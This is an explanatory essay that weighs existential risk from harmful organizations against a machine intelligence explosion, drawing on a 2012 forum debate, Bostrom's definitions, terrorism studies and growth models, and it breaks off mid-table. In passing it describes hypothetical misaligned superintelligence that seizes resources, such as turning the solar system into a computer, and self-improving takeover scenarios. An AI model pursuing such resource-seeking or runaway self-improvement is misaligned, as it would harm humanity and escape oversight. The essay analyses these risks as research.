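# Harmful Human Organizations or a Singularity: How the Two Existential Risks Are Compared

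## The claim that harmful organizations are the nearer threat

An existential risk is a risk that humanity dies out or permanently loses most of its potential. Since the early 2010s, people who study these risks have repeatedly disagreed about which one to work on. Some hold that the gravest danger is a singularity, a break in history that would follow if machines began to improve their own intelligence at an accelerating pace. Others answer that powerful and possibly hostile intelligences already exist as states, corporations and other groups of people, and that these will do great harm before any such machine can.

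At the end of 2012, a user named sbenthall gave an early statement of that answer in *Intelligence explosion in organizations, or why I’m not worried about the singularity*, a post on LessWrong, a discussion forum about rationality and AI. Judging by the username and subject, the writer is probably Sebastian Benthall of the UC Berkeley School of Information, whose *Don't Fear the Reaper* (2017) disputes the same singularity argument, but the post doesn't confirm this.

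### The argument of 2012

Sbenthall began by restating the argument many people on the forum then made for worrying about a singularity, naming Luke Muehlhauser and Anna Salamon of the Singularity Institute, a nonprofit concerned with AI risk, as examples. The first four steps below set out that argument, and the other three are sbenthall's own.

1. Machines are becoming more intelligent.
2. Once an intelligence is far enough above the human level, it will try to enhance itself, because more intelligence helps with almost any goal. It will end up as a very powerful superintelligence, hungry for resources.
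3. If that superintelligence is not sufficiently humanlike or "friendly", the result could be a disaster for humanity.
4. Machines are unlikely to turn out humanlike or friendly unless people take precautions.
5. Organizations are intelligences too. Economists routinely model them as having preferences, and they have a great deal of power to bend the world toward what they prefer.
6. Many organizations already surpass any single human at the skills their goals call for, and they work to widen the gap: they raise money, buy computing power, fund AI research and hire analysts.
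7. So if the motives of one or more of these organizations are too unlike human motives (if the organizations are "mean", in sbenthall's word), people have the same reason to fear them as to fear an unfriendly machine.

By "organization" sbenthall meant any group of people who coordinate their actions, together with the information technology they use. On this view, a company's thinking happens in its data centers as well as in its employees' heads, so it is not limited by the size of a human skull. Muehlhauser and several commenters still rejected step 6, arguing that organizations lack the versatility of a human mind and cannot rebuild themselves as software might.

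Even if every step is granted, the argument supports a weaker claim than the one in its title, because step 7 is conditional. Sbenthall opened by describing a world already full of "probably unfriendly" intelligences, but gave no counterpart to step 4 that would explain why organizations should normally be expected to be mean, and stopped there to see how the forum would receive a first post. Sbenthall also did not dispute the logic of the first four steps. If they hold, finding a second danger does not reduce the first.

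A commenter asked why concern about organizations should make anyone stop worrying about the singularity. Another replied that sbenthall was simply more worried about unfriendly organizations because they were the "nearer-term issue". A further comment said that nobody was denying that artificial general intelligence (AI with abilities as broad as a human's) would be more powerful than organizations, only claiming that organizations are powerful enough to cause huge problems first. The argument then depends on the word "already" in step 6.

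Later versions of the claim have tended to go further. The science fiction writer Ted Chiang gave a BuzzFeed essay the title "The Real Danger To Civilization Isn't AI: It's Runaway Capitalism". He argued that an imagined superintelligence and modern capitalism are much alike, because each pursues a single goal (paperclips for one, money for the other) and ignores the rest of what people value. A reply on the blog Slate Star Codex, *Maybe The Real Superintelligent AI Is Extremely Smart Computers* (2018), accepts the comparison and extends it to evolution and politics, which optimize for reproduction and electability in much the same relentless way. But the similarity doesn't show which threat is nearer or greater. To call capitalism the real danger, Chiang needed a further premise about how much harm each would do or how likely each is.

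### What the terms mean

Superintelligence, in the definition the philosopher Nick Bostrom made standard, is an intellect that greatly exceeds human performance in "virtually all domains of interest". A chess program falls far short of this. Whether any organization comes near it depends a good deal on whose interests determine which domains count.

An intelligence explosion is rapid growth in a system's intelligence, in which each improvement helps the system make the next. The phrase goes back to the statistician I. J. Good, who used it in 1965. *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* quotes Good and distinguishes an intelligence explosion from a "singularity" in the looser sense of a general acceleration of technology. A footnote in the paper uses "agency" rather than "agent" to include well-coordinated groups, so writers on the singularity side were familiar with the idea that a group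 could be the intelligent party.

Bostrom offered a simple model of how such growth would go, which Benthall sets out:

dI/dt = O / R

Here I is the system's intelligence, O is the effort going into improving it (Bostrom's "optimization power") and R is "recalcitrance", the system's resistance to improvement. If the system applies part of its intelligence to improving itself and outside researchers add a fixed amount of effort, then O = aI + b. If R stays constant, intelligence grows exponentially. If R instead rises in proportion to intelligence, perhaps because the easy improvements come first, the growth rate levels off at a constant and there is no intelligence explosion.

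From this and an analysis of prediction, Benthall concluded that a machine could not improve much by rewriting its own software and would need better hardware and data. He concluded that people worried about AI "should put their attention elsewhere", chiefly on rules for data and computing hardware. The 2012 post reached a similar conclusion without challenging the singularity argument, by claiming that something else would come first, whereas the 2017 paper disputes one of the argument's steps. Benthall admits that the case is not decisive, and the limits it identifies (no system can do better than a perfect calculation, for instance) are of little help in judging how far today's systems are from reaching them.

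The singularity is the change people expect to follow an intelligence explosion. The philosopher David Thorstad, a critic of the hypothesis, describes it as a basic break in history, after which humanity's fate depends mostly on how it interacts with artificial agents. The term comes from mathematics, where a singularity is a point at which a quantity goes to infinity, but the historical claim does not require infinite growth. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, from the research nonprofit Forethought, identifies a class of growth that is faster than exponential but never reaches a vertical asymptote. Truly singular growth would require the time for each cycle of the feedback loop to shrink rapidly toward zero.

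Misaligned AI is AI whose goals differ from what people want in ways that lead it to do harm. Participants in the 2012 discussion mostly called it "unfriendly". In the classic example, from *Existential Risks* (Bostrom, 2002), someone asks a superintelligence to solve a mathematics problem, and it converts the whole solar system into a giant computer to work out the answer, killing the person who asked. The machine does this without malice. On sbenthall's account, an organization can likewise be "mean" without malice if its motives are sufficiently unlike ours.

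Bostrom's paper also gave the usual definition of existential risk, as one where an adverse outcome would "annihilate Earth-originating intelligent life or permanently and drastically curtail its potential". Bostrom reaches this definition by sorting risks by scope (personal, local or global) and intensity (endurable or terminal). An existential risk is both global and terminal. A global catastrophe, as most people now use the phrase, is a worldwide disaster from which humanity could still recover, so it falls among the risks Bostrom classed as global but endurable.

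Bostrom counts a Nazi-style Reich lasting a decade as endurable, though he calls it extremely horrible and notes that it could be terminal for persecuted groups. A nuclear exchange between India and Pakistan is also not an existential risk, though it could be terminal for the cities hit. Under this definition, however many people an organization murders, it poses an existential risk only if it could kill everyone or make its rule permanent. Writers on the subject call the second possibility lock-in, meaning a state of affairs that becomes practically impossible to reverse.

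In these definitions, whether something is a "risk" depends on what people know at the time. Before the first atomic test, some people worried that the explosion might ignite the atmosphere. Physicists now know that it could not have, but Bostrom still counts the test as an existential risk because nobody could be sure then. A singularity that turns out to be impossible would likewise be a risk today for anyone unable to rule it out.

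### Sooner, worse, or more deserving of effort

People who call harmful organizations the nearer threat may mean that organizations will do their damage sooner, that they will do more damage, or that they deserve more of our effort now. Each claim needs its own evidence, but the 2012 discussion shifts from one to another more than once.

The claim that organizations are the nearer threat is the easiest to support, since they already exist and have done terrible things, but it doesn't show that they are the greater threat. Seasonal influenza will arrive this winter and the next pandemic may be decades away, yet few would conclude that seasonal influenza is worse. Sbenthall conceded something close to this in the comments, accepting that a rogue AI could kill everybody, whereas a dominant organization would still preserve some people. The reply was that an overriding concern with humanity's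 total survival makes sense only for someone with no stake in other current power struggles. That may or may not be right, but it is an argument about values rather than timing.

The step from "sooner" to "more effort now" also fails because predicting when a threat will arrive doesn't settle how important or tractable it is to work on today. A similar issue arose when the computer scientist Oren Etzioni argued against the idea of an existential threat from superhuman AI, citing a survey in which experts did not expect such systems any time soon. Allan Dafoe and Stuart Russell replied that Bostrom's case had never assumed they were imminent. In *Beyond Near- and Long-Term* (2020), Prunkl and Whittlestone retell the exchange and suggest that the two sides really disagreed about how important and how tractable it is to work on the problem today.

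Greater severity would not settle which risk to prioritize either. Bostrom's early paper treats a risk as more serious, other things equal, when our actions can make its probability significantly greater or smaller. Suppose, using made-up figures, that a million dollars spent against harmful organizations cuts the chance of an existential catastrophe by one in a million, while the same sum spent on AI safety cuts it by one in a hundred thousand. The money does ten times as much good in AI safety, even if organizations are the more likely cause of catastrophe and would strike first. If the figures were reversed, the money would do more good against organizations, even if a singularity were the greater danger. One reply to the 2012 post used this kind of reasoning, objecting that plenty of people already fight harmful organizations.

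Timing still matters somewhat, because if organizations destroyed civilization in the next ten years, precautions against a later singularity would protect nobody. Work on a distant danger can also sometimes wait until people know more about it, but only if the work will go quickly once it starts. Bostrom points out that people can't learn from a first failure with existential risks, so the precautions have to be in place beforehand. If a danger is twenty years away and preparing for it takes twenty years, the work has to start now.

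*Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (2025) reports that critics of the focus on existential risk had made their case largely in blog posts, opinion pieces and social media, with hardly any rigorous scholarship. The paper reconstructs three of their arguments premise by premise, including the Distraction Argument, which is a claim about where attention should go.

### Two senses of "near-term"

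"Near-term" can describe when a harm begins or how long its effects last, and Prunkl and Whittlestone found that writers on AI ethics regularly conflate the two. In common usage, a near-term issue arises now or soon and has mostly immediate consequences, while a long-term issue arises far in the future and has very lasting ones. Neither term clearly covers a harm that begins soon and never ends. Prunkl and Whittlestone ask, for example, whether injustices that present-day algorithms perpetuate could have irreversible effects on inequality.

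Harm from an organization can begin soon and still have long-term effects. A government that seized worldwide power next year and held it for a decade would be near-term in both its start and its effects, and by Bostrom's standard humanity could recover. If the same government could never be removed, the harm would begin just as soon, but its effects would last as long as those of extinction. Readers who take "nearer-term issue" to mean passing troubles will underrate that second government, while those who think only of the starting date may treat every brutal regime as permanent.

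Prunkl and Whittlestone also treat certainty as a separate question, although it is often included under the same label. Andrew Ng, a prominent AI researcher, compared worrying about advanced AI to worrying about overpopulation on Mars, where nobody has yet set foot. He was objecting that we understand advanced AI too little to work on it productively. Putting organizations first probably appeals to people partly for a similar reason, since historians have documented what harmful organizations do and nobody has ever seen a singularity. That may be a sound reason to work on organizations, but it concerns how much we know, and it would hold even if both dangers were expected at the same time.

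### What a comparison has to settle

The first step is to name the organizations and ask whether any of them could cause an existential catastrophe, as opposed to a terrible but recoverable one. The next is sbenthall's step 6, which asks whether organizations resemble a superintelligence closely enough for reasoning about one to apply to the other. Then one can ask how likely each danger is and how soon it could strike and, separately, how bad each outcome would be and whether anyone could undo it.

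The comparison so far treats the two dangers as rivals, which may be a mistake, because organizations build AI and AI makes organizations stronger. We need to consider how each danger changes the odds of the other before it makes sense to ask where an extra year of work or an extra million dollars would do the most good, and whether using it on one danger takes anything away from the other.

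## Which organizations could cause an existential catastrophe

sbenthall's definition of an organization covers a village choir with a mailing list as well as Exxon, the Catholic Church and the Chinese army, so the claim that organizations threaten humanity can't be about all of them. Goetz made a similar claim about corporations on the same forum, in *The UFAI among us* ("UFAI" is short for unfriendly AI), and readers soon questioned its scope. One cited the monuments of ancient Egypt and the human sacrifices of the Aztecs, and wondered whether the term meant anything if any human group could qualify. Another complained that people who call corporations unfriendly AIs rarely say the same of governments or religions. Goetz eventually admitted using the term more for its emotional impact than for its accuracy.

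A few organizations want mass death, and more want to rule. Many want only profit or security but do harm in pursuing it, and any organization can do harm through carelessness. Whatever its aims, an organization poses an existential risk only if it has the means to do damage that would reach everyone alive or be impossible to undo.

### Whether organizations have goals

Sorting organizations by their aims assumes that they have aims of their own. Many people would say that only a company's owners and managers have aims. If so, an organization is harmful only because harmful people run it, and keeping such people out of power would remove the danger.

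Kuipers (2012), in *An Existing, Ecologically-Successful Genus of Collectively Intelligent Artificial Creatures*, argues that corporations are agents. Kuipers, a computer scientist, uses the definition from a standard AI textbook, in which an agent is anything that can be viewed as perceiving its surroundings through sensors and acting on them through actuators. A corporation fits, since it has goals, makes plans and spends resources to carry them out. Some of its knowledge is in databases and memos, but most is in the minds and skills of its staff. It reasons partly through fixed business procedures, and partly by having the relevant people check one person's decision against the company's priorities. Kuipers extends the argument to governments, churches, unions and nonprofits, so the complaint about singling out companies doesn't apply here.

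Organizations vary a good deal in how separate they are from their members. A tiny firm is in effect the same agent as its founder. Kuipers argues that Apple was a separate agent from Steve Jobs because it fired him in 1985. But Jobs lost a struggle with other senior managers, so one could say that their goals prevailed. Kuipers anticipates this objection and replies that corporations make decisions through such struggles, much as brains do through competing signals among neurons. That description is reasonable, but it doesn't show that Apple had any goal the winning managers didn't share.

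Goetz comes closer to showing that an organization can have goals of its own. Suppose Joe works at Apple and wants more money for himself. If he could make Apple serve that goal, it would try to make him rich, but it tries to make itself rich instead. It acts as though it had copied Joe's goal and replaced Joe with itself, which Joe had no reason to arrange. A commenter replied that "make money for Apple" is a roundabout way of saying "make money for Apple's shareholders", so the goal still belongs to human beings. To find organizations whose goals really differ from those of the people nominally in charge, the commenter suggested starting with the "Iron Law of Bureaucracy", the science fiction writer Jerry Pournelle's rule that people devoted to the organization itself end up controlling it, at the expense of people devoted to its official purpose.

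Pournelle's rule is an aphorism, not a finding. The sociologist Robert Michels made a related argument in 1911, based on a study of European socialist parties. He argued that as a party grows, keeping the organization going becomes an end in itself. But he also held that a small group of leaders comes to dominate any large organization. This partly supports both sides, since organizations drift away from their founding purposes while a few people at the top make many of the decisions.

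For existential risk, it may be enough to ask whether the harm would stop if someone else took over. Mass terror in the Soviet Union subsided after Stalin died in 1953, which suggests that much of it depended on him. An oil company, by contrast, keeps selling oil when its chief executive changes. *Who shapes global risk*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, describes a 2020 report by Althaus and Baumann, who blame some of history's worst atrocities on dictators who had traits such as narcissism and sadism and controlled powerful states. Keeping such people out of office might well prevent another Stalin, but it would do little about the harm an oil company causes.

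### Groups that want everyone dead

Torres (2016), in *Agential Risks*, argued that researchers on existential risk had studied dangerous tools and neglected the agents who might use them. A world with one doomsday weapon and warlike inhabitants could be more dangerous than a world with many such weapons and peaceful inhabitants. Torres therefore asked who would press a "doomsday button" if everyone could reach one. An agent who wants human extinction must be willing to die and want everyone else to die too, which excludes nearly all states and political terrorists. North Korea and al-Qaeda want to change humanity rather than destroy it, and even suicide bombers usually die so that some group can live on.

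Torres lists five kinds of agent that might cause an existential catastrophe on purpose: a superintelligence, people with idiosyncratic motives, radical environmentalists, religious terrorists and rogue states. Torres includes rogue states because they might impose a permanent tyranny, not because they might want extinction. For the human agents, the argument rests largely on guesses about what past killers would have done with better weapons. Torres thinks the Columbine school shooters would have destroyed humanity if they could, which is plausible, but they were two teenagers acting on their own, not an organization. Torres found some religious groups that hoped for the destruction of the world and others that committed mass suicide, such as Heaven's Gate, 39 of whose members died in 1997, but no notable group that had done both.

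Kallenborn and Ackerman (2023) argue in *Existential Terrorism* that one reason such groups are rare is that few ideologies support killing everyone. Among eight billion people, a few almost certainly want humanity gone, but a person acting alone is much less likely to bring that about than a group, and a group needs a shared ideology. Kallenborn and Ackerman identify three that might support it: the belief that a corrupt world has to perish before a better one can begin, the belief that nature needs to be rid of people, and a strong form of negative utilitarianism. On that last view, reducing suffering is what matters morally, so a world with nobody in it could count as an improvement. In 2023 they knew of no violent group that had explicitly adopted it. According to *Who shapes global risk*, a related ideology called efilism lay behind the 2025 bombing of a fertility clinic in Palm Springs,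 though the attacker used a conventional weapon.

Writers on this subject most often cite Aum Shinrikyo, a Japanese cult that grew out of a yoga studio and had about 10,000 members in Japan by 1995. Yuki, Hough and colleagues interviewed and corresponded with its former leaders for *Aum Shinrikyo* (2011), and Bleek's *Revisiting Aum Shinrikyo* draws lessons from their findings. The cult's founder, Shoko Asahara, first predicted an apocalypse that his followers could help avert, then one that only they would survive, and finally one that they should hasten. After a humiliating defeat in the 1990 parliamentary elections, the cult set about making biological weapons. It spent millions of dollars on various unconventional weapons, bought land in Australia hoping to find uranium, and sent members to an archive in Serbia to research Nikola Tesla's writings on earthquake machines.

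The biological attacks apparently harmed no one, not even the cult members who accidentally exposed themselves. Bleek thinks Aum most likely never obtained a dangerous strain of either organism it worked with. Even with one, it would probably have failed, because its people lacked hands-on experience with such organisms and had only crude ways to spread them. Its chemical weapons did work, and on March 20, 1995, members released the nerve agent sarin on the Tokyo subway, killing 13 people and injuring thousands.

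Aum had money and some trained scientists, and the police largely ignored it for several years, yet it came nowhere near causing a global catastrophe. It may not have wanted extinction either. According to *Who shapes global risk*, the scholar Mark Juergensmeyer interviewed members after the subway attack and concluded that they expected to survive a nuclear apocalypse caused by others and then hold power in Japan. The case is therefore weak evidence that some organizations really want to end the world, but it is better evidence that such an organization would struggle to do so. Bleek warns that much of Aum's failure came from bungling, which a later group might avoid.

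A weak group could also do great harm by obstructing the response to another threat. Kallenborn and Ackerman imagine an asteroid on course for Earth and a sympathizer inside NASA who sabotages the mission to deflect it. This would take far less skill than building a weapon that could kill everyone, but it would work only if an asteroid were already heading for Earth.

### Why capability favors large organizations

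Aum had to get many things right in succession. Sandberg and Nelson (2020), in *Who Should We Fear More*, built a simple model in which a biological attacker must complete every step in a chain. In the model, a few actors have far more power than the rest, and an actor's chance of success at each step rises with its power along an S-shaped curve.

Some made-up figures show why the length of the chain matters. Suppose 10,000 weak groups each have a 10 percent chance of completing any given step, and one strong organization has a 90 percent chance. For a chain of n steps, the expected number of successes is:

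weak groups: 10,000 × 0.1ⁿ

strong organization: 0.9ⁿ

If the attack takes a single step, about 1,000 of the weak groups succeed, and the strong organization adds little to the risk. With four steps, the expected number of successes is one for all the weak groups combined and 0.66 for the strong organization. With six, the weak groups' total drops to 0.01, while the strong organization still has a better than even chance of success. Sandberg and Nelson likewise found that if an attack occurs, the perpetrator is probably powerful, but that weaker actors quickly become the more likely perpetrators as the number of steps falls.

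We can infer from the result who would be responsible if an attack happened, but not how likely an attack is. The comparison covers only actors who are trying to cause extinction, and if Torres is right that states hardly ever want that, there may be no strong organization among them.

AI could shorten the chain or make some of its steps easier. In August 2025 the AI company Anthropic reported that a criminal had used its Claude model to steal data from at least 17 organizations and extort money from them, on a scale that would previously have taken a team. That November it reported that a group it believed to be sponsored by the Chinese state had used Claude to do most of the work in an espionage campaign against about 30 targets, and had broken into a few of them. Neither case came close to an existential catastrophe. Both show that AI can save labor in computer intrusion, but not that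 it would have supplied the laboratory experience Aum lacked.

### Groups that want to rule

States have the means that Aum lacked, and some of their rulers have had almost unlimited ambitions. Kallenborn and Ackerman think it overwhelmingly likely that Hitler or Stalin would have tried to bring the whole world under totalitarian control, given the means and the opportunity. They keep this possibility separate from their main argument because scholars disagree about whether permanent tyranny should count as an existential catastrophe. Bostrom's definition could include it. Torres suggests that a state like North Korea might expand until it governed everyone, or that a demagogue might capture a world government that began as benign.

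Historians disagree about how many people the regimes of Hitler, Stalin and Mao killed, but the total is certainly in the tens of millions. These killings are strong evidence that a state can cause a catastrophe and that ordinary officials and soldiers will help it do so, but much weaker evidence that a state could cause an existential one. Even 100 million deaths would have been about 4 percent of the 2.5 billion people alive in 1950. A crueler dictator would still have strong reasons to stop well short of killing everyone, because rulers need soldiers to fight and farmers to grow food.

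An organization could also cause an existential catastrophe by holding power permanently, though the history of past regimes is mildly reassuring. Nazi Germany lasted 12 years before other states destroyed it. Stalin's successors dismantled much of the terror, and Mao's abandoned much of Maoism within a few years of his death. None of these regimes governed the world, so each had outside rivals, and none found a way to preserve its leader's program after his death. A future regime might not face the same limits, particularly if AI allowed a small group to seize and keep power without needing many people to cooperate. That argument depends on new technology, and counting the victims of past regimes does little to support it.

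Kuipers expects domination by corporations to lead to people's subjugation rather than their extinction, much as chickens and dairy cows are in no danger of dying out. Corporations can outlive any human being, so they can accumulate wealth for a very long time, and competition eliminates the ones that fail to protect it. They spend some of that wealth on influencing voters and the law. If this process could never be reversed, it might qualify as an existential catastrophe, but Kuipers doesn't think it is inevitable. American law, for example, already lets a for-profit company consider its workers and the environment if it can justify doing so by its shareholders' long-term interests. Kuipers gives good reasons to worry about corporate power, but no reason to think that people have permanently lost the ability to limit it.

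### Organizations that would do it without meaning to

*Who shapes global risk* argues that the organizations already endangering the world are large, legal and well funded, so attention to terrorists is largely misplaced. The essay draws on a 2021 article by Luke Kemp, who blames most existential risk on military-industrial complexes, the fossil fuel industry and big technology companies. The people in these organizations probably don't want to ruin the world. They accept the danger because they can make money and a competitor might otherwise get ahead, while the rest of humanity bears much of the risk.

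Nuclear-armed states are the clearest example. Kristensen and Korda (2026) estimate in *World nuclear forces* that nine states held 12,187 nuclear warheads in January 2026. About 9,745 of these were in military stockpiles for potential use, roughly 130 more than a year earlier. An estimated 4,012 were deployed with operational forces. The Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI), which publishes the estimates, believes that 2,100 to 2,200 of the deployed warheads were on ballistic missiles kept on high alert.

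None of the nine nuclear-armed governments wants to destroy humanity. Eight say they keep their weapons for security, and Israel neither confirms nor denies having any. Torres points out that a state hoping to win power with nuclear missiles would have to guess, perhaps wrongly, how many it could use before it set off a nuclear winter, in which smoke from burning cities blocks sunlight and crops fail. Kallenborn and Ackerman also note several near misses in which early-warning systems raised false alarms.

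Whether a nuclear war would be existential is less clear. Some analysts doubt that a single nuclear winter would kill everyone, and a RAND Corporation scientist argues in Scientific American's *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?* that even an AI would find it hard to cause human extinction. If extinction is hard to cause deliberately, a government that blundered into war probably wouldn't cause it either. But the survivors might fail to rebuild, and nobody has been able to test that.

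The fossil fuel industry is harder to classify. It affects everyone, and *Who shapes global risk* accuses it of knowing about global warming for decades while paying for misinformation. But Torres treats climate change mainly as a "context risk", one that makes other dangers worse by causing conflict and social collapse. If Torres is right, the industry makes an existential catastrophe more likely but probably wouldn't cause one by itself.

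Torres lists few agents that would deliberately cause a catastrophe, because few have a motive to. Carelessness requires no such motive, and Torres expects that far more agents could cause a disaster by accident than would ever cause one on purpose. Even professionals make serious mistakes. A laboratory at the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention once accidentally contaminated a fairly harmless flu sample with a strain of bird flu that had killed 386 people since 2003. For now, usually only a well-equipped organization can make a mistake on a global scale, so the main candidates are again governments, large laboratories and the companies that build advanced AI. If one of those companies built a misaligned superintelligence out of haste, the catastrophe would fall under both risks, harmful organizations and a singularity.

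### Why survival so far proves little

No organization has yet ended the world, but this is weak evidence that none could. Kallenborn and Ackerman point out that if terrorists ever killed everyone, nobody would be left to study how they did it. We can only examine failed attempts, which may differ from a successful one in the ways that matter. The same applies to wars and accidents, because anyone who looks back over history will find that humanity survived it, whether the danger was always small or we were lucky.

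Even without this problem, the record would be too short to settle much. If the chance of a nuclear war that ended humanity had been 1 percent a year since 1945, the chance of surviving 80 years would have been 0.99⁸⁰, or about 45 percent. At 0.1 percent a year, it would have been about 92 percent. Our survival therefore favors the lower estimate by only about two to one, although the two imply very different futures. It is much stronger evidence against a yearly chance of 10 percent, which would have given us less than one chance in 4,000 of surviving this long. The record for engineered pathogens and advanced AI is much shorter.

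## Whether organizations can become superintelligent

In step 6 of the 2012 argument, sbenthall claimed that many organizations already surpass any single human at the skills their goals require, and that they keep working to widen the gap. Harmful organizations and a singularity need separate estimates unless organizations can widen that gap explosively. In that case, the two are one kind of danger, and a single estimate could cover both.

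The economist Glen Weyl of Microsoft Research goes further than sbenthall. In a November 2025 talk reported in Harvard Gazette's *Rethinking — and reframing — superintelligence*, he said that superintelligence has existed for thousands of years, because corporations, democracies, religions and cultures all have abilities that people lack on their own. They do, but even two people carrying a sofa can do something neither could do alone, so this isn't enough to make a company resemble the machine in the singularity argument. The company would also have to use its abilities to increase those abilities, and keep doing so long enough to get far ahead of everyone else.

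### How organizations improve themselves

An organization can do things that none of its members could work out how to do. One commenter on *Intelligence explosion in organizations, or why I’m not worried about the singularity* gave the example of a McDonald's, whose staff probably couldn't invent a restaurant but can produce a decent hamburger on demand by following instructions from headquarters. Sbenthall's example was the pharmacy chain CVS. It collects data whenever a customer swipes a loyalty card and searches the data for patterns that help it decide what to stock and what to charge, something no individual could do.

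Organizations also improve the tools they use to improve themselves. Many software companies rely on an issue tracker, a program that lists bugs and planned features and helps developers divide up the work. Some companies write their own. Sbenthall argued that when these companies improve the tracker, their developers coordinate better, which speeds up later improvements, including those to the tracker itself. Another commenter mentioned Eclipse, a program for writing software that its own developers use to build it.

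If an organization lacks a skill, it can hire someone who has it. A critic in the thread objected that general intelligence means being able to learn new skills. Deep Blue, IBM's chess computer, could only play chess, whereas people can learn the flute even though their distant ancestors never saw one. Sbenthall replied that an organization that needed flute music would hire a flute player. Hiring is often quicker than learning, and it works for almost any skill that somebody already has. But a company can't hire a physicist better than the best one alive, and the singularity argument is about a machine that keeps improving after it passes the best human.

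### Breadth, speed and quality

Muehlhauser objected that organizations are too narrow to be superintelligent. He defined superhuman intelligence as being at least as good as humans at nearly every skill they use to achieve their goals, including social manipulation and composing music. An organization may be better than most people at digging oil wells, but one that also excelled at proving theorems, doing AI research and writing novels would be unusual. Sbenthall answered that only the skills relevant to an organization's goals should count. Muehlhauser replied that he had stipulated a definition of intelligence in their conversation and wasn't going to argue about definitions.

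Neither standard quite suits the comparison. Sbenthall's is too easy to meet, since a thermostat has every skill relevant to its goal. Muehlhauser's is stricter than the danger requires, because an organization could take over the world without being able to write a good novel. Benthall later pointed out that an intelligence explosion depends only on the skills involved in increasing intelligence. Bostrom lists six "cognitive superpowers" that would speed such an explosion: improving intelligence, strategy, social manipulation, hacking, technology research and economic productivity. A large state employs people who are good at all six, so narrowness is not much of an obstacle to its becoming superintelligent, though there may be other obstacles.

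Bostrom distinguishes three kinds of superintelligence. A speed superintelligence does what a human mind can do, only much faster. A collective superintelligence combines many smaller minds into a system that far outperforms any existing one. A quality superintelligence is at least as fast as a human mind and thinks much better. AISafety.info, a site that explains AI risk to newcomers, concludes that corporations come closest to the collective kind. They can design every part of a smartphone or sell coffee in thousands of places at once, because people can split such work into human-sized pieces and do them in parallel.

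Some work can't be divided among many people. However many programmers a company hires, they will never write an operating system in a minute, and a thousand grandmasters can't play great chess at one second a move. According to AISafety.info, ten thousand average physicists probably couldn't have invented general relativity either, as Einstein did. We can't test this, and real physics departments try to hire Einsteins rather than average physicists. But some problems do seem to require one mind to hold all the pieces at once.

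Bostrom reserves the term "collective superintelligence" for systems much more powerful than any current human group, so by definition no organization today qualifies. Whether today's organizations are dangerous, and whether one could grow into a collective superintelligence, are separate questions.

### Slow talk and staff who cannot be copied

Several commenters in 2012 thought that organizations were limited by the people who make them up. One estimated that people take in speech or text at no more than 60 bits per second, while the optic nerve carries about 10 million, and expected connections between brain areas to have roughly the same capacity as the optic nerve. On those figures, the parts of a brain exchange information more than 100,000 times faster than the members of a committee. The comparison somewhat understates how much committee members can communicate, because the optic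 nerve carries raw signals, whereas a sentence can convey a great deal to someone who already knows the background. Still, it can take an hour to explain an idea that formed in a second. Armies and emergency services cut their delays to seconds, but only by limiting the kinds of task their people handle.

Skills also spread slowly between people. One commenter noted that training two programmers to understand a piece of software takes a company about twice as long as training one. A computer can copy a program, with everything it has learned, in far less time. The physicist David Deutsch has argued that we have no reason to single out AI as a break with the past, since billions of humans already exist. *Criticisms of intelligence explosion* answers that digital minds would have advantages over those billions in speed, copying and the coordination of goals.

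Employees have lives of their own, so companies use bonuses and stock options to make them care about the firm. States similarly encourage a national identity. A critic of sbenthall took the number of such schemes as a sign that none works very well. Copies of a machine might all want the same thing, but another commenter doubted that this would last. After running on separate computers for a while, the copies would have had different experiences and might find it only slightly easier to cooperate than strangers do.

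Organizations may become less efficient as they grow. The first reply to sbenthall linked to an article about the physicist Geoffrey West, who found that cities become more productive per person as they grow but companies earn less per employee. Sbenthall replied that a company can have falling returns per employee and still be extremely profitable, and that an AI might face falling returns too. A later comment added that diminishing returns are compatible with exponential growth. By many measures, each scientist now discovers less than scientists did in the 1890s, yet the century that followed was the most productive in the history of science. Diminishing returns therefore make an intelligence explosion harder but don't rule it out.

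Most of these handicaps exist because the staff are human, and a company can replace people with machines one task at a time. One commenter could think of no way for an organization to improve itself explosively without AI. If that's right, a company whose intelligence exploded would be the site of a singularity. Its owners' aims might matter a great deal, but the explosion would come from the machines and have little to do with the ordinary ways that companies improve.

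### When one improvement leads to the next

All sides in the 2012 thread eventually agreed that organizations improve themselves and that some improvements make others easier, but they disagreed about how much. One critic compared the process to a nuclear chain reaction, whose outcome depends on how many other atoms each splitting atom causes to split, on average.

Suppose each improvement makes possible 0.9 of another. Ten improvements then lead to nine more, those nine to about eight, and so on until the process dies out. Starting from a single improvement, the total is:

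1 + 0.9 + 0.9² + 0.9³ + ... = 1 / (1 − 0.9) = 10

If each improvement instead enables 1.1 more, every round produces more improvements than the last, and the total grows without limit. After 50 rounds, the first process yields about 0.005 of an improvement per round, and the second yields about 117.

The critic thought that companies were well below 1 and a self-improving AI would be above it, but offered no measurement of either. Small errors in the estimate matter a great deal near the threshold. A factor of 0.5 gives two improvements in all, 0.9 gives ten and 0.99 gives a hundred, so an organization slightly below the threshold could still change a lot before it ran out of ideas.

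The factor also doesn't account for how long each round takes. If a round takes a year, a factor of 1.1 means growth of 10 percent a year, which a successful company might manage for a while without alarming anyone. If a round takes a week, the same factor makes the weekly output of improvements 142 times larger after a year. Another commenter noted that the whole economy already grows exponentially, at a few percent a year. People have to hold meetings, retrain and adjust to new procedures, so a round of improvement in an ordinary organization probably takes months at least.

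A commenter argued that if organizations could easily make themselves vastly more powerful, some would have done it already, because plenty of them want to. Someone replied that Google had improved a lot since its early days and hadn't stopped. That is true, but companies have been reinvesting their profits and reorganizing their staff for centuries, and none has outgrown the rest of the world combined. This history is fairly strong evidence against explosive self-improvement by ordinary means. It is much weaker evidence about companies that can automate their own research, since there were none until recently.

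### Benthall's model of growth

The growth equation that Benthall takes from Bostrom, dI/dt = O / R, expresses the same disagreement. With effort O = aI + b and constant recalcitrance R, intelligence grows exponentially. Bostrom, in Benthall's reading, never considered that recalcitrance might itself rise with intelligence. If it rises in a straight line, so that R = cI + d, then:

dI/dt = (aI + b) / (cI + d)

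As I becomes very large, b and d have almost no effect and the growth rate approaches a/c, so intelligence rises by about the same amount in each unit of time.

Suppose a system devotes a tenth of its intelligence to improving itself and gets no outside help, so O = 0.1I.

| Intelligence (I) | Growth rate if R = 1 | Growth rate if R = 0.1I + 1 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1 | 0.09 |
| 10 | 1 | 0.5 |
| 100 | 10 | 0.91 |

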